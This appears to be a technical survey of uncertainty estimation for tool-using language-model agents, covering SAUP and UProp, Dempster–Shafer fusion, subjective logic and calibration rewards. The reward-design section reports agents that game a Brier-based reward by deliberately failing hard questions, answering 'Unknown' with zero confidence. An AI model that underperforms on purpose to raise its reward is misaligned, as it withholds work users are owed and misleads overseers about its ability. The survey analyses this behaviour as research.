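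The difference from Bayes' rule is clearer with two tools. Suppose toxic and harmless compounds are equally common, and two independent classifiers, each right 90% of the time, both return "toxic". Under the log-odds rule, their agreement raises the probability of toxicity to 98.8%. If the agent adds their entropies instead, it gets 0.94 bits, nearly the uncertainty of a coin toss. Because entropies are never negative, consulting another tool can never lower the sum. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy expect the approximation to become less accurate when agents use several tools, and over repeated rounds of calls as early errors accumulate.

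An agent with many functions to choose from can also make mistakes when writing the call. The strong tool approximation leaves out the model's uncertainty about the call. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) introduces a benchmark for measuring this uncertainty.

### Many steps: SAUP and UProp

An early method for longer runs, Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation, came from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*. They worked with agents that alternate between a thought, an action and an observation, where the observation is whatever the tool returns. Each step i gets an uncertainty Uᵢ, the average negative log-probability of the words in the model's thought and action, and a weight Wᵢ. The score for a run of N steps is their weighted root mean square:

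U_agent = √( (1/N) × Σ (WᵢUᵢ)² )

Squaring gives highly uncertain steps more influence. For step uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 with equal weights of 1, the ordinary average is 0.40 and the root mean square is 0.49. If the last step has a weight of 2, the root mean square rises to 0.94.

In the simpler version, the weight is the sum of two distances, one measuring how far the run has drifted from the question and the other how poorly the tool's result matches the thought and action that led to it. The main version feeds these distances into a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a sequence of observations. The states are "on track", "moderately off" and "far off", and people have to label example steps before training.

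Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o on three question sets. On StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions need several facts, SAUP reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81, compared with 0.60 to 0.71 for the best method that didn't combine steps. Most of that gain came from the learned weights, since the unweighted root mean square scored between 0.58 and 0.72. On HotpotQA, whose questions also need several facts, the weights didn't help GPT-4o (0.778 with them and 0.782 without).

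Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, replaced the labelled weights with a calculation of how much uncertainty each decision inherits from earlier ones. If y_t is the decision at step t, then

H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x) + Σ_{i<t} I(y_t; yᵢ | y_{i+1}, …, y_{t−1}, x)

The first term is intrinsic uncertainty, the doubt that remains about this decision when all the earlier ones are fixed. The sum is the extrinsic, or inherited, uncertainty. Each term in the sum is a mutual information, which measures how much the doubt about this decision would fall if an earlier one were known.

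Suppose an agent is equally likely to look up either of two compounds with similar names, and the compound it picks completely determines the agent's conclusion. The intrinsic uncertainty at the final step is zero, because the agent has no doubt about what to conclude for that compound. The inherited uncertainty is 1 bit, which a method that measures uncertainty only at the final step leaves out.

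Calculating the mutual information exactly would mean exploring every possible run, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of steps. UProp instead samples ten runs and, at every step, ten possible decisions. It then approximates the uncertainty inherited from a decision y as

−log Σₙ K(d(yₙ, y))

where yₙ are the sampled alternatives, d is the distance between two decisions, based on how similar their text is, and K is a function that shrinks quickly as the distance grows. Similar alternatives pass on little uncertainty, while scattered ones pass on a lot.

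Duan and colleagues add up the totals for all the steps and argue that the sum estimates the entropy of the whole run, but this isn't true in general. In the example with two compounds, the run has 1 bit of entropy because the first choice determines everything after it, yet the totals for the two steps add up to 2 bits. Duan and colleagues also divide the sum by a factor that grows with the length of the run and the inherited share, which makes long and short runs easier to compare. The final number is best treated as a risk score.

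UProp was a somewhat better risk score than the alternatives. Across five models, it averaged an AUROC of 0.771 on Linux operating system tasks and 0.628 on StrategyQA, compared with 0.748 and 0.593 for the best single-step method averaged over the run. On the Linux tasks, removing the part of the score inherited from earlier decisions lowered AUROC by 0.044 to 0.067, which suggests that those decisions carry useful information.

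Both methods nevertheless omit the term that matters most for an unreliable tool, the uncertainty about whether its result is correct. Duan and colleagues assume that the environment's response is fixed once the agent has made its decisions, so a classifier that consistently calls a harmless compound toxic adds nothing to the score. SAUP uses the tool's result but measures only how well it matches the request, and a false result can match perfectly. Neither method produces a calibrated probability, and Lin and colleagues show that even calibrated confidence at every step would not guarantee calibration for the whole run.

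### Newer tests, and the case for revising

*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later found smaller benefits when comparing the methods on six newer open models and three sets of agent tasks. Averaged over the tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 for SAUP and from 0.57 to 0.84 for UProp, depending on the model. SAUP beat plain entropy by at most 0.05. UProp's advantage over entropy was 0.03 or less on five models and 0.075 on the sixth. The paper's own method, which links related steps in a graph and counts failed calls and empty or conflicting tool responses as uncertainty, averaged between 0.58 and 0.86. Those signals can't reveal when a tool returns false but plausible information, although they do detect visible failures.

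On two sets of yes/no questions, *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found both methods close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.59 for SAUP and 0.46 to 0.58 for UProp. It used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in a setting where one agent hands its judgment to another, which differs from the original experiments. SAUP is also hard to reproduce exactly. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tests only an adapted version because the paper's records lack separate thoughts and step-level labels.

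A more basic objection is that agents recover from early doubts. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, and no average, maximum or minimum over the steps did better. Halfway through, no single measure exceeded 0.60. The researchers attribute this to abandoned searches. On one set of web-browsing questions, the agent explicitly changed direction in 87% of runs. Doubt about an abandoned search is a poor guide to whether the answer the agent eventually finds elsewhere is correct. They didn't test SAUP or UProp, but both methods keep counting uncertainty from earlier steps.

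Shi and colleagues make a related criticism, that these methods score risk without specifying how new evidence should change the agent's belief. Their alternative keeps a weight for each candidate answer and revises the weights when evidence arrives. In one version, the update is

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(ρ)

where a trained network supplies ρ for each candidate from the evidence and the model's internal state. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with ρ in place of a log-likelihood, so new evidence can reduce uncertainty as well as add to it. The method had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set, including 0.80 and 0.77 on BoolQ. However, the network learns ρ from training questions and has no input for a tool's measured error rate, so its updates could be too strong or too weak for a tool whose errors differ from those in the training data.

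## The case for keeping ignorance separate from probability

Suppose an agent can use either of two search tools. One was right in 500 of 1,000 checks, and the other has never been checked. If the agent starts by treating every level of reliability as equally plausible, it will estimate that each tool is right 50% of the time. It should still treat them differently, because further checks would barely change its estimate for the tested tool but could greatly change its estimate for the untested one. If each tool then passed ten checks, the estimate would rise to 50.5% for the tested tool and 92% for the untested one.

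The figure of 50% alone hides this difference. That is the main complaint of researchers who study evidence fusion, the combination of uncertain reports from several sources. Their best-known framework, Dempster–Shafer theory, builds on *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, in which Dempster (1967) replaced single probabilities with upper and lower ones and gave a rule for combining sources. Glenn Shafer turned this into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. In *Constructive Probability*, he describes the central idea as splitting the evidence into intuitively independent parts, judging each part alone, and combining the judgments by formal rules.

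### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts with a list of possible answers, called the frame Θ, exactly one of which is true. A mass function m distributes a total of 1 over nonempty sets of these answers. For the toxicity question, mass on {toxic} or {harmless} supports that answer, and mass on {toxic, harmless} is uncommitted.

*Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (Liu and Yager, 2008) gives the example of someone who finds a scrap of newspaper with a blizzard forecast for tomorrow. The finder regards the forecast as infallible but is only 75% sure that the paper is today's. An old paper would be no evidence about tomorrow's weather, so "blizzard" gets a mass of 0.75 and the other 0.25 stays uncommitted. "No blizzard" gets no mass because nothing supports it.

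Two sums describe the support for a set of answers A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all B contained in A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over all B that overlap A

Belief, Bel, counts only the mass that implies A, while plausibility, Pl, counts all the mass compatible with A. In the example, a blizzard has a belief of 0.75 and a plausibility of 1, while "no blizzard" has 0 and 0.25. Heads has a belief and a plausibility of 0.5 for a coin known to be fair, but a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 for a coin about which nothing is known. Ordinary probability is the special case in which all the mass lies on single answers, so belief and plausibility are equal.

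Dempster's rule combines two independent mass functions:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C) / (1 − K), summed over all B and C whose overlap is exactly A

The rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and gives each product to the answers that sets B and C both allow. It discards the products for which B and C have no answer in common, which add up to K, and scales up the rest to a total of 1.

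In another example from Liu and Yager, a witness with poor eyesight says that a bank robber was big, which fits Tony and Dick but not Smith. They treat the testimony as 60% reliable, so {Tony, Dick} gets 0.6 and the remaining 0.4 is uncommitted. A blurred video gives 0.8 to Smith and 0.2 to {Tony, Dick}. The testimony for the pair contradicts the video evidence for Smith, so the rule discards their product, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Dividing what is left by 0.52 gives Smith 0.615 and the pair 0.385. The rule doesn't divide the pair's share between Tony and Dick, because the evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

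### Two doctors who disagree

In 1984, the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the most famous objection to this rule. In a common version, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as contradictory and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

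*An Introduction to the DSm Theory*, which proposes a rival rule, shows that the tumour would get 100% however small a share each doctor gave it, as long as neither share was zero. If both were zero, Dempster's rule would give no result, as Cohen (1986) points out in *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions*.

The usual remedy is discounting, which weakens a report before combining it with others. If a source is reliable with probability α, every mass in its report shrinks to α times its size, and the rest becomes uncommitted. At 90% reliability, each doctor's favoured disease gets 0.891, the tumour 0.009, and 0.1 is uncommitted. The surviving products are:

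- meningitis: 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891
- concussion: 0.1 × 0.891 = 0.0891
- tumour: 0.009² + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0019
- uncommitted: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

They add up to 0.190. Dividing by this total gives about 47% each for meningitis and concussion, 1% for the tumour and 5% uncommitted. Other levels of reliability give the following results.

| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Uncommitted |
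|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 99.99% | 33% | 33% | 34% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 49% | 49% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 47% | 47% | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 44% | 44% | 0.9% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 0.7% | 33% |

Allowing a one-in-ten-thousand chance that each doctor is unreliable cuts the combined belief in a tumour from 100% to 34%. The absurd 100% arises because one doctor ruled out concussion and the other ruled out meningitis, so only the tumour remains if both are right. Bayes' rule would also give 100% with equal priors and the two reports as likelihoods. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (Jøsang, 2001) calls opinions that leave no room for doubt "dogmatic" and argues that no rule can combine them sensibly when they conflict.

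Critics reply that the discount is arbitrary. *DSmT* questions why one published solution discounted the doctors by 20% rather than 15% or 22%, and adds that a conflict does not prove either source unreliable. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts discounting when the reliabilities are known beforehand, but not as a repair after the result looks wrong. Between 80% and 99%, the choice of discount barely affects the ranking of the diseases in the table, which partly answers the objection. But it changes the uncommitted share more than twentyfold, which matters to an agent that uses this share to decide whether to ask for help.

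Cohen thinks the deeper problem is that the theory assesses reliability as if nobody had seen the reports, although a sharp conflict between them is a reason to trust the doctors less. Dempster's rule makes part of this correction implicitly. If each doctor starts with a reliability of 90%, the products that remain after combining the reports are mostly those in which one doctor is unreliable, and together they imply a reliability of only about 47% for each.

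### Subjective logic

Jøsang built a simpler calculus for yes/no claims, called subjective logic. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. It also has a base rate a, which says how to convert uncertainty into a probability:

P = b + a × u

The opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, the model that the Bayesian controller used for a source's track record. After r observations for the claim and s against it,

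b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The search tool with 500 successes and 500 failures gets the opinion (0.499, 0.499, 0.002), and the untested tool gets (0, 0, 1). With a base rate of one half, both have a probability of 50%. A source with eight right claims and two wrong ones gets the opinion (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) and a probability of 75%, the same as in the Beta calculation.

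When a source reports an opinion (b, d, u) and the agent's trust in the source is (b_s, d_s, u_s), the trust-discounting operator gives

b′ = b_s × b, d′ = b_s × d, u′ = d_s + u_s + b_s × u

and leaves the base rate alone. Jøsang notes that this is equivalent to Shafer's discounting. Distrust turns into uncertainty, so a known liar has no more influence than a stranger. For Bayes' rule, by contrast, a source that is wrong 90% of the time is good evidence for the opposite of what it reports.

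Discounts multiply along a chain of sources. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) applies this to an agent that plans with a world model, a learned simulator of its surroundings. In one example, trust is 1 for the first two imagined steps, 0.61 at the third and 0.37 from the fourth onwards. Once trust falls, it can't rise again at later steps. This rule suits a simulation in which each state depends on the one before it, but not an agent that can abandon a bad lead.

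Discounting also handles rare claims badly. Suppose long testing has given the agent a trust opinion of (0.8, 0.2, 0) for the web page whose source is right 80% of the time. The page states without reservation that a compound is toxic, and 10% of such compounds are toxic. The discounted opinion is (0.8, 0, 0.2), so the probability is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 82%. Bayes' rule multiplies prior odds of 1 to 9 by a likelihood ratio of 4 and gives 31%. The results differ because discounting applies the base rate only to the uncommitted 20%.

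An agent can avoid most of this error by treating the base rate as a separate piece of evidence, with a mass of 0.1 on "toxic" and 0.9 on "harmless". Combining this with the page by Dempster's rule gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 36%. This still differs from 31% because the calculation treats a mistaken source as uninformative rather than wrong. Subjective logic has more suitable tools for a classifier with measured error rates. *PaTAS* (2025), which uses the logic to assess trust in neural networks, describes operators that generalise Bayesian reasoning through conditional opinions. These can represent separate error rates for toxic and harmless compounds, which a single trust score cannot.

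### Averaging opinions

Opinion pools are an older and simpler way to combine probabilities. A linear pool takes a weighted average of the probabilities, and a logarithmic pool takes a weighted average of their log-odds, with weights that add up to 1 in both cases. Suppose two equally weighted sources put a tool's reliability at 99% and 50%. The linear pool gives 74.5%. The log-odds are 4.60 and 0, so the logarithmic pool gives log-odds of 2.30, or 91%.

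Neither pool accounts for where the 50% came from. Suppose the 99% rests on 98 checks, all successful. Jøsang's consensus operator, which later work calls cumulative fusion, adds up the observations behind each opinion. If the source that gave 50% had no data, the combined estimate stays at 99%. If it had seen 500 successes in 1,000 checks, the estimate falls to 54%. A linear pool could come close to both figures if its weights reflected the amount of evidence, but someone would then have to record that amount alongside the probability, as the fusion theorists recommend.

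The consensus operator has its own weakness in this case because it hides the conflict between the two records. Adding 98 successes to the record of 1,000 checks leaves an uncertainty of only 0.2%, although a tool that fails half the time would almost never pass 98 checks in a row. The two records probably describe different tasks or versions of the tool.

The pools differ more sharply on Zadeh's doctors. The linear pool gives meningitis and concussion 49.5% each and the tumour 1%, close to the discounted result. The logarithmic pool eliminates any disease to which either doctor assigns zero probability, so the tumour again gets 100%.

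### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can explain the difference between the two search tools without a separate quantity for ignorance. The Beta distribution is wide for the untested tool and narrow for the tested one, so ten successes move the untested tool's estimate much further. *Higher Order Probabilities* (Kyburg, 1987) shows that ordinary joint distributions can always replace probabilities about probabilities. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 1987) argues that information about the accuracy of a probability is already part of the model that produced it. For yes/no claims, Jøsang's own formulas support the Bayesian view, since they convert any opinion with some uncertainty into a Beta distribution and back.

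Fusion theorists answer that the distribution needs a starting point. Liu and Yager object that Bayesian statistics gives an unknown coin a 50% chance of heads, just like a fair one, and so mixes a lack of belief with disbelief. The starting point can also depend on how someone divides the options. If "toxic" and "harmless" are equally likely, the probability of toxicity is 50%. If the options are "carcinogenic", "toxic in another way" and "harmless", equal probabilities make it 67%. A wholly uncommitted mass function gives toxicity a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 with either list.

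That advantage disappears when the agent has to state one number. The standard conversion, the pignistic probability, divides uncommitted mass equally among the answers it covers, so the result again depends on the list of answers. Pearl (1992), in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, asks why anyone should keep belief functions in full detail if decisions ultimately require ordinary probabilities. He also interprets belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which differs from the probability that the claim is true. An agent's final confidence is a probability of being correct, so the agent can't directly substitute belief for it.

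Jøsang uses the Ellsberg paradox as evidence that ignorance affects even a single decision. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. In subjective logic, red and black both have a probability of one third, but the opinion about red has no uncertainty and the one about black has an uncertainty of two thirds. Jøsang's ordering uses uncertainty only to break ties, ranking the more certain opinion higher. This reproduces both choices, but if black's probability were slightly higher, the ordering would rank black above red, however little anyone knew about the urn.

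Shafer (1978) gives a more general answer in *Two Theories of Probability*. He argues that Bayesians rarely have a complete prior distribution to update in practice. They use Bayes' theorem to organise judgments made after the evidence is in, so Bayesian theory, like the theory of belief functions, should be credited only for how well it organises those judgments. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems*, a paper from the 1980s, adds that a distribution over probabilities raises the original doubt again, because nobody has explained why the higher-level numbers should be certain. The same doubt applies to masses, since an agent that cannot justify a reliability of exactly 90% does not justify the figure by calling it a mass of 0.9.

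Dempster's rule can also lose the ignorance it is supposed to preserve. Pearl's example is the three prisoners problem. One of three prisoners, A, B or C, will be executed, each with probability one third. A asks a guard to name one of the others who will be spared, and the guard names B. If A is the victim, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how he would choose. The probability that A is the victim therefore lies between 0 and one half. Dempster's rule puts it at exactly one half, with no uncommitted mass. According to Pearl, Shafer replied that the rule does not apply to such cases, and Pearl asked for a precise test to identify them in advance. Liu and Yager respond that belief functions were never meant to represent a range of possible probabilities.

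The Bayesian argument is better when someone has counted a tool's errors, because the counts give both the probability and its uncertainty. The case for keeping ignorance separate is stronger for a web page of unknown origin, because any prior over its reliability would be a guess. Even then, the agent could report a probability and note how little evidence supports it, without adopting Dempster's rule.

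### Use in language-model systems

There is little evidence that these methods improve language-model agents' confidence estimates. Several recent systems use the same mathematics for related tasks. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) discounts human annotators' labels according to each annotator's reliability, then combines them. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) has language models debate a question and uses Dempster–Shafer rules to combine each model's evidence with that of selected peers. The result guides what the model writes next. Dempster's rule assumes that the evidence is independent, which is doubtful once the models have read one another's answers.

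*InfoGatherer* (2026) directly compares masses with probabilities. Its agent receives a vague medical or legal question, retrieves passages from textbooks or legal reference works, and asks a simulated client for missing facts. A language model reads each passage and assigns masses. It can put all the mass from a firm statement on one answer, but leaves some uncommitted when the statement is hedged. The agent combines passages by Yager's rule, which adds the products of contradictory masses to the uncommitted mass instead of discarding them. If Zadeh's doctors were taken at face value, this rule would leave 99.99% of the mass uncommitted. The agent answers when one option reaches a pignistic probability of 85%, and abstains if none does within 15 turns.

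The researchers also built a version that extracts ordinary probabilities from the same passages. The version with masses was more accurate in all four comparisons. On 211 legal questions, it found the right answer 66.5% of the time with gpt-5-nano and 64.3% with Qwen3 32B, compared with 61.3% and 57.9% for the version with probabilities. On 1,273 medical questions, it scored 69.3% and 68.1%, compared with 67.5% and 64.2%. It also needed slightly fewer turns. However, its lead on the legal questions with gpt-5-nano amounts to only about 11 questions.

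These results do not refute Pearl's reply. The Bayesian version used single probabilities, set equal wherever a passage gave none, rather than distributions that could have recorded how much evidence lay behind each number. The study measured success and the number of turns, and its plots define confidence differently for each method, so they can't show which method is better calibrated. The masses also depend on how firmly a passage is worded and not on how often its source is right, so a false statement would receive as much mass as an equally confident true one.

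## The case for training agents to state calibrated confidence

Bayes' rule and evidence fusion need someone to supply numbers, such as error rates or masses. An agent could instead learn from experience how far to trust its tools. During training, it answers questions whose answers the developers know, states its confidence in each answer, and receives a reward that depends on whether the answer is correct and how confident it was.

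Suppose the agent practises on thousands of compounds like the toxicity example, where a third of flagged compounds are toxic. If the reward is highest when the stated probability matches that share, the agent should learn to state a 33% probability after a flag, even without knowing the classifier's sensitivity. It would also learn to allow for its own mistakes, such as misreading the result, because they also affect how often it is right. This is the best argument for training agents this way, since developers rarely know the error rate of every step between question and answer.

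Training for accuracy alone gives a wrong answer the same reward whether the agent states 99% confidence or 10%, so the agent has no incentive to lower its stated confidence.

### How search and code change confidence

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first asked whether all tools make a model overconfident. They ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, in three set-ups: without a tool, with instructions to use one, and after reinforcement learning in how to use it. They tested web search on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and a code interpreter on three sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups, so lower is better.

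| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructed to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Using search raised the agent's confidence in wrong answers, while using code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the agent wrongly treats text that shares words with the question as support for its answer.

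The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because the tool and the subject changed together. All the search questions were factual and all the code questions were mathematical, and the two tools also had different training methods. Testing both tools on the same questions would help separate these effects.

Using code didn't make the model well calibrated either. After training, its confidence in wrong answers to mathematics problems was 87–89%, about the same as its confidence in wrong factual answers without any tool. Instructing the model to use code, without training, also lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6%, so some of the first drop in confidence may reflect its trouble writing programs. That can't explain the second drop, because training raised accuracy to 77.0%.

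### Rewards for honest confidence

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is highest when a forecaster states the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is one example. Xuan and colleagues used it in a reward that they took from Damani and colleagues, who had developed it for models without tools. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

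R = y − λ(q − y)²

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − λ[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

Its derivative with respect to q is 2λ(p − q), so the best report is q = p for any positive λ.

The size of λ still matters, because the agent also chooses its answer. An honest attempt earns p − λp(1 − p) on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. With λ = 1, the attempt earns p² on average, which is always better than failing on purpose, though only slightly better for hard questions. With λ = 2, it earns p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The agent then does best by deliberately failing every question it would probably get wrong.

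Tan, Lin and colleagues observed this in practice in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions with some of the source documents removed. With λ = 2, accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% for a model trained only to be accurate. Some models learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the reward was the Brier score alone, with nothing for a correct answer, accuracy fell almost to zero. With λ = 1, accuracy stayed close to that of the accuracy-only model.

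Xuan and colleagues were nevertheless wary of λ = 1, because a correct answer with 0% confidence and a wrong answer with 0% confidence both earn 0. They tried λ = 1/3 and also designed a margin-separated reward:

- correct answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

A correct answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. To find the report that this reward favours, we can set the derivative of the expected reward to zero. This gives β₁p(1 − q) = β₂(1 − p)q, and therefore

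q = pβ₁ / (pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂)

For any p between 0 and 1, the agent's best report equals p, the true probability that its answer is correct, only if β₁ = β₂. Otherwise the agent does best by reporting the true odds multiplied by β₁/β₂. If an answer has a one-third chance of being correct, the best report is 20% when β₂ is twice β₁ and 50% when β₁ is twice β₂. A general theorem by Tan and colleagues on which rewards favour honest confidence also leads to the condition β₁ = β₂.

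When the two weights are equal, the margin-separated reward is the earlier Brier reward on a different scale. Dividing it by 1 + β gives y − λ(q − y)² with λ = β/(1 + β), so β = 1/2 corresponds to λ = 1/3. At λ = 1/3, a correct answer earns at least 2/3 and a wrong one at most 0. The separation that Xuan and colleagues consider essential is therefore not unique to their new reward.

### Results for search agents

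Xuan and colleagues trained three models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They also tested the agents on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions that weren't in the training data. The table gives accuracy and ECE on that set.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 34.8%, ECE 0.610 | 40.7%, ECE 0.441 | 42.2%, ECE 0.287 |
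| Brier, λ = 1 | 21.2%, ECE 0.027 | 24.4%, ECE 0.050 | 33.1%, ECE 0.036 |
| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 35.8%, ECE 0.203 | 40.5%, ECE 0.177 | 40.1%, ECE 0.127 |
| Margin-separated | 36.6%, ECE 0.192 | 40.9%, ECE 0.150 | 41.8%, ECE 0.106 |

The margin-separated reward cut calibration error by more than 60% on all three models and barely changed accuracy. It also improved the ranking of answers, raising AUROC from 0.702 to 0.763 for the smallest model. The reward with λ = 1 produced the lowest calibration error but led to far fewer correct answers. An agent can be very well calibrated if it gives up on hard questions and says that it has failed.

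For the 3- and 4-billion-parameter agents with the margin-separated reward, the ECE and the Brier score were within 0.003 of each other on every question set. This would happen if an agent almost always stated 0% or 100%, since both measures would then roughly equal the share of answers for which its confidence was completely wrong. If that is the reason, the agents learned to sort their answers into two groups and not to state intermediate probabilities, such as the one-third probability in the toxicity example.

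*DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) later compared several rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B with each, and the Brier reward did better than the margin-separated reward instead. Averaged over eight question sets, the ECE was 0.518 with accuracy-only training, 0.300 with the margin-separated reward and 0.188 with the Brier reward at λ = 1. Accuracy was 37.0% with accuracy-only training, 36.7% with the Brier reward and 33.5% with the margin-separated reward. On Qwen3-4B, however, it was the Brier reward that lowered accuracy. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on the model and training details as well as the reward formula.

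The reward that Xu and colleagues propose multiplies the stated confidence, clipped to between 10% and 90%, by +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with partial credit for partly correct answers. This is not a proper scoring rule. If p is the agent's chance of being right and q is its clipped confidence, the expected reward is (2p − 1)q, so the agent maximises it by stating at least 90% whether p is 51% or 99%. In the experiment, the method still had an ECE of 0.178, slightly better than the Brier reward, and the best AUROC. This may be because a short training run on a small model stops well before the agent learns to state the confidence that maximises the reward. The method also rewards a second confidence, stated after the last search and before the answer. Even without special training, this earlier confidence was somewhat better calibrated than the one stated after the answer.

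Rescaling the accuracy-only agent's confidence after training gave the lowest ECE in that comparison, 0.151. This removed the overconfidence, but the rescaled confidence carried almost no information about which answers were correct. Its AUROC was only 0.538, and its Brier score was close to 0.25 on every question set, which is what an agent would get by stating 50% for every answer.

### Teaching a model to judge what it retrieves

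The rewards above depend only on the agent's final answer and confidence, so the agent has to work out for itself which search results to trust. Three other methods give it more help with this.

The NOVA study, which found low calibration scores for RAG, also tested how bad passages affect confidence. Liu and colleagues gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage that supported the right answer, then added two others. When the added passages were irrelevant, average confidence rose. When they supported a wrong answer, confidence hardly changed, even though calibration worsened most in this case.

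Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) reported in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* that unrelated documents rarely raised models' confidence. They used older models and medical multiple-choice questions, and measured the probability that a model assigned to its chosen option. The effect of unrelated documents may therefore depend on the model and on whether researchers measure its internal probabilities or its stated confidence.

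NOVA trains models to ignore irrelevant passages and to rely on what they knew before the search if passages contradict one another or none of them helps. To create training examples, Liu and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and kept those that labelled the passages correctly, applied these rules and had the best Brier score. They then trained each model on about 2,000 of these responses.

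Training lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) across four models from 0.41 to 0.30. Training on only the answers and confidence values from the same examples left the average at 0.41, so the models gained from learning to assess the passages, not from copying suitable numbers. The benefit carried over from passages written for the experiment to results from a real search component, where the ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30.

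The rule about contradictions makes sense when the agent has no idea which source is better, but otherwise it ignores useful information. Two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time cancel out exactly if they disagree. If one source is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, their likelihood ratios are 19 and 1.5, so when they disagree the evidence still favours the better source by almost 13 to 1.

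*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models that may decline to answer. A model's confidence is the average probability it gives to the words of its answer, so the user never sees it. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, minus a Brier penalty. The reward for declining depends on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. If one of five answers is right, then with a uniform Beta prior there is an 89% probability that the model's true accuracy on the question is below 50%, and declining earns +0.39. If four of the five are right, declining earns −0.39.

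On three question sets and two models, this training reduced the average ECE from 0.35 to 0.24. That figure covers only the questions the models answered, and the training changed which ones those were. On Natural Questions, the reported scores imply that Llama 3 8B answered about 64% of the questions before training and 39% afterwards. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43% to 69%, while its ECE fell from 0.318 to 0.193. Declining more of the hard questions could account for that whole improvement, even if the model became no better at stating its confidence accurately.

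A third method attaches a reliability score to the evidence itself. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Calibration*, worked with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. A small model proposes a path through the graph and estimates how likely the path is to lead to the right answer. In training, the target for this estimate is

(0.5 + correct answers on the path) / (1 + all answers on the path)

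For the question "What is the name of Snoopy's brother?", a path to Snoopy's siblings finds Spike and Belle. One of the two is right, so the path scores 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. Restricting the path to males leaves only Spike and raises the score to 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A larger language model then reads the scored paths and states an answer and a final confidence.

With GPT-3.5-turbo as the larger model, the expected calibration error (ECE) on one question set was 0.031. It rose to 0.212 when the researchers removed the scores but kept the same paths, while answer quality barely changed. On a harder set, the ECE was about 0.18 even with the scores. The full method also reduced calibration error for three newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

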